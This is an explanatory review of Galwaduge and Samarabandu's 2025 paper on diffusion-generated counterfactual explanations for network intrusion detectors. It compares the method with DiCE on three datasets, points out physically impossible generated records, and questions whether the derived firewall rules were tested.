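A network intrusion detector classifies records of traffic, with features such as the number of packets and the length of the connection, as ordinary or as part of an attack. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, argue that analysts need explanations they can act on quickly, which feature scores alone don't provide. Their method uses a diffusion model to turn an attack record into similar records that the detector accepts as ordinary. They compared it with existing methods on 1,000 attacks from each of three datasets:

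| Dataset (number of features) | Attacks with a counterfactual, new method | Features changed, new method | Attacks with a counterfactual, DiCE | Features changed, DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 (34) | 100% | 17.9 | 99% | 33.2 |
| CIC-DDoS-2019 (32) | 99% | 16.3 | 4% | 3.8 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 (49) | 100% | 30.7 | 100% | 3.6 |

The new method was reliable and took less than two seconds per attack, but it changed more than half of the features on average. DiCE changed far fewer features on the third dataset, but took 36 seconds. Wachter and colleagues' original search found no valid counterfactuals on any of the three datasets. A method that works for loan data may therefore fail on network traffic.

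Some of the new method's counterfactuals are also impossible. Galwaduge and Samarabandu print five counterfactuals for one attack, and two of them describe a single packet with a maximum length of 0 bytes and a total length of 77,926 bytes.

Even a realistic counterfactual is harder to use in security analysis, because the attacker is the one who could make the change. A loan applicant can raise their savings, but an analyst can't ask an attacker to send different packets. An attacker who sees a counterfactual that makes an attack look ordinary can also use it to avoid detection.

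Galwaduge and Samarabandu turn many counterfactuals into rules for the defender. They train a decision tree to separate the attack records from their counterfactuals, then read off the limits it uses, such as a range of protocol numbers combined with a limit on the variation in packet delay. A firewall could block traffic that falls on the attack side of these limits. For two types of attack left out of the detector's training data, these rules used more specific features than rules based on real ordinary traffic.

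More specific rules are not necessarily better, because the tree may have learned quirks of the generated records, such as packets without length. Galwaduge and Samarabandu did not test the abstract's claim that the rules can filter out attacks effectively. A proper test would also have to measure how much ordinary traffic the rules block.
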